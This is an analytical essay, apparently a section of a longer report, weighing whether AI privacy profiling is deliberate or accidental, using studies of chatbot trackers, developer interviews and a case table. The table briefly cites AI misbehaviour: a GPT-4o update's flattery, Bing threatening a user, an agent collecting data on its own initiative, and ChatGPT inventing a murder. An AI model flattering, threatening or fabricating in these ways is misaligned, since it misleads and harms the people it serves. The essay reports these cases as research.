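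Documents are better evidence of intent than profit is. German authorities discovered that some of the cars photographing streets for Google Street View were also collecting data from private Wi-Fi networks. Zuboff cites a summary of a US regulator's report, which found that Google had intercepted the data intentionally and for business purposes. Many of its engineers and supervisors had reviewed the code and design documents. Google's business interest gave reason to doubt that the collection was an accident, but their review of those documents showed how many people could have known about it.

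### Trackers in chatbots

In a more recent test, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues looked for advertising trackers on the websites of nine conversational AI services and in the Android apps of the eight that had one. All nine services used at least one outside advertising or tracking service, and the researchers identified 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the websites and three of the apps disclosed material from conversations, such as titles, prompts, web addresses or screenshots. They often sent it with an identifier that could link it to a particular user.

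This is good evidence that the companies chose to use trackers. Some trackers started only after a user had accepted non-essential cookies, so somebody had presumably classified them as non-essential and set them to wait for consent. But a company can choose a tracker without wanting it to collect conversations.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues show how this can happen in *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They recorded the network traffic of 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026 and, on nine of those that leaked conversations, traced which script had read which part of the page. Ordinary tracking scripts report the title of the page a visitor is on, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's website. But a chatbot often treats each conversation as a separate page and gives it a title that summarises what the user asked, so the unmodified script sends that summary to the tracking company.

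Trackers received conversation titles from 21 of the 42 platforms and the user's exact words from nine. The researchers describe this collection as inadvertent, and the mechanism supports that description. The collection is also another example of a coherent fault, because scripts read the title the same way on eight of the nine platforms they traced.

These leaks were partly the result of deliberate design. Trackers also collected email addresses, and on the education and legal platforms they mostly converted them into codes that companies can use to recognise the same person elsewhere. Somebody had to design that conversion. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation title and the user's email details in the same request to Meta and to the owner of TikTok. The tracking companies had built tools to identify people, and the chatbot companies had, perhaps without realising it, given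 those tools much more private information to collect.

The companies that gained most may not have been the ones that made the mistake. Google received over 40% of the tracker traffic from the 25 general-purpose chatbots in the study. A chatbot company benefits from measuring its visitors and ads, but it doesn't obviously earn more when Google learns that a user asked about anxiety. The claim that companies profit is too vague to establish which company wanted what.

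Other evidence shows that chatbot companies can prevent the leaks. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found outside services on 17 of 20 chatbots, but no user's identity or conversation exposed in a private chat. The companies may have known what ordinary chats revealed and protected only the private ones, or they may simply have loaded fewer scripts in private mode.

Bekos and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers during the study, and that TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers notified it. A quick fix is consistent with either an honest oversight or a company that didn't want to be caught. The researchers also notified the other platforms that were still leaking. If a leak continues after that notice, the company foresees it, whatever it knew before.

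Neither Oliveira's team nor Bekos and colleagues observed what the tracking companies did with the conversations. Their studies therefore show that the companies collected data that could feed a profile, but not that they built one.

### What AI developers know about privacy risks

A company can profit from intrusive profiling that its engineers never noticed. *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 35 people who worked on consumer AI products at 25 companies. Few showed awareness of the privacy risks that AI creates or makes worse. When they discussed privacy, 14 mentioned leaks and unauthorised access, and 10 mentioned linking data to a particular person. Only two mentioned the reuse of personal data for a new purpose.

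Their employers often gave them little reason to look further. Nineteen cited legal or policy compliance as a motive for privacy work. One technical lead said that people who did this work properly finished less and got promoted more slowly. A software engineer said that his team didn't consider privacy until users had a good experience. In such a company, a profile could remain in use for years because it improved the product and nobody was responsible for finding it.

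The interviews are better evidence that this can happen than that it explains any particular case. The researchers didn't ask about specific AI risks, so a participant who didn't mention one may still have known about it. At least one clearly understood the problem of inferred traits, because he pointed out that a postcode can stand in for race. The sample might also make developers look better informed than they are, since every participant had some experience of privacy work.

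A risk can be foreseeable even when awareness of it is low. In *Privy* (2025), 11 practitioners used a structured guide to identify privacy risks in AI products they had worked on. The group was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, but the exercise took only a one-hour session. The sceptic is right not to accept ignorance as a full excuse, because a company that could do the same and doesn't is careless. But a company can be careless about profiling people without intending to do it.

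### Human decisions in the main cases

Somebody chose to build every system discussed so far, but they may not have intended all of its effects on privacy. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an artist with a rare medical condition who found what she thought were photos from her medical record in LAION, a large set of images used to train AI. People decided to assemble the images, but that doesn't mean anyone decided to include her medical photos.

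In the table, "chosen" means that people selected that part of the system. A harm is foreseeable if a careful developer or operator could have expected it.

| Case | Data collection | Objective | Inference | Use | Harm foreseeable? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priva-See | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Yes | Strong |
| Keyword exclusions in X's ads | Chosen | Chosen | Partly chosen, through the keywords | Chosen | Yes | Strong |
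| Community Notes | Chosen | Chosen | Viewpoint chosen, politics not | Chosen | Yes | Strong |
| X's follow suggestions | Chosen | Chosen | Apparently not chosen | Apparently not chosen | Yes | Moderate, from a reconstruction |
| Recommender trained on shared links | Chosen | Chosen | Not chosen | Not chosen | Yes, though it served no users | Strong |
| Sensitive notes in ChatGPT's memory | Chosen | Chosen | Against OpenAI's rules | Memory chosen, these notes not | Yes | Fairly strong |
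| Career advice that changes with a user's sports | Users' own words | Chosen | Not chosen | Not chosen | Yes | Moderate for the change, weak for an inference |
| Training on simulated users' approval | Chosen | Chosen | Mostly supplied in the profiles | Not chosen | Yes | Strong in simulation, weak for real products |
| GPT-4o update | Chosen | Chosen | None shown | Flattery not chosen | Yes | Strong for flattery, none for profiling |
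| Trackers in chatbots | Trackers chosen, conversations apparently not | Chosen | None shown | Unknown | Yes | Strong for the leak, none for profiling |
| Bing and von Hagen | Web search chosen | Chosen | Requested by the user | Threats not chosen | Partly | Good for the replies, weak for their cause |
| MJ Rathbun | Chosen by the agent | Chosen | Not chosen, if the operator is truthful | Not chosen, if the operator is truthful | Partly | Moderate |
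| ChatGPT's false murder story | Source unknown | Chosen | None, as the crime was invented | Not chosen | Yes | Good for the answer, weak for its cause |

People chose the objective in every row, so every case involves a human decision. But choosing an objective doesn't show that they intended the profiling, just as deciding to drive doesn't show that a driver intended to crash. The decision would support the sceptic only if it were about the inference or its use, and the available evidence suggests that in the two recommenders it wasn't.

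The recommender trained on shared links is the clearest counterexample. Its builders expected its embedding to capture politics, but they trained it without political labels, so their expectation can't explain why it did.

Neither the table nor incident databases can show how common unintended profiling is. Lee, Yang and colleagues analysed 321 AI privacy incidents, but they sorted them by how AI had changed the risk, not by whether anyone had intended it. They also checked a random 69 of the 685 incidents that the database hadn't labelled as privacy issues, and found privacy risks in 11. At that rate, about 109 of the 685 would involve privacy. If people can miss the privacy problem in an incident journalists have already reported, they are even more likely to miss a profile hidden in an embedding. Deliberate profiling is easier to document because it tends to leave prompts, labels and contracts.

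Every harm in the table was arguably foreseeable. This is partly because a risk looks obvious once someone has published a study of it, and partly because researchers tend to look for problems they already suspect. Still, the sceptic can fairly say that these cases provide little evidence of profiling that a careful company could not have anticipated.

### Whether the claims support one another

The sceptic might accept that each claim is weak alone but argue that they are convincing together. A pattern that is both coherent and profitable does seem more suspicious than a pattern that is only one of these.

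But the two facts are linked. If the music service rewards its software for listening time, and listening time brings in revenue, training will tend to produce coherent, profitable patterns. Suppose the sad songs would be profitable in 95% of cases where someone had aimed for them and 90% of cases where training had produced them. Learning that they were profitable would then raise the odds that someone had aimed for them, rather than that training had produced them, only from 1.5 to about 1.6. An email in which a manager asked for the songs would raise those odds far more.

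The other two claims don't show that intrusive profiling requires intent or careful design. Anyone who believes in unintended profiling would still expect people to have chosen the system's data and objective, since ordinary optimisation needs both. The work that went into Priva-See shows what it takes to produce a readable list of chosen traits on demand, but a recommender can sort people by politics without one.

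Parts of the argument are right if stated more narrowly. Someone who wants to sell a profile or apply it elsewhere usually has to name the trait first, and a company that finds a profitable profile and keeps it has made a decision. Profit is also a good reason to demand a company's training objectives and internal documents before accepting that the profiling was accidental.

Intrusive profiling can hardly require careful design, because the design was careless in most of the cases where nobody seems to have chosen the inference. X's engineers could have tested whether their embedding revealed users' politics, and OpenAI could have checked more thoroughly what ChatGPT was saving. More careful design might have prevented those profiles.
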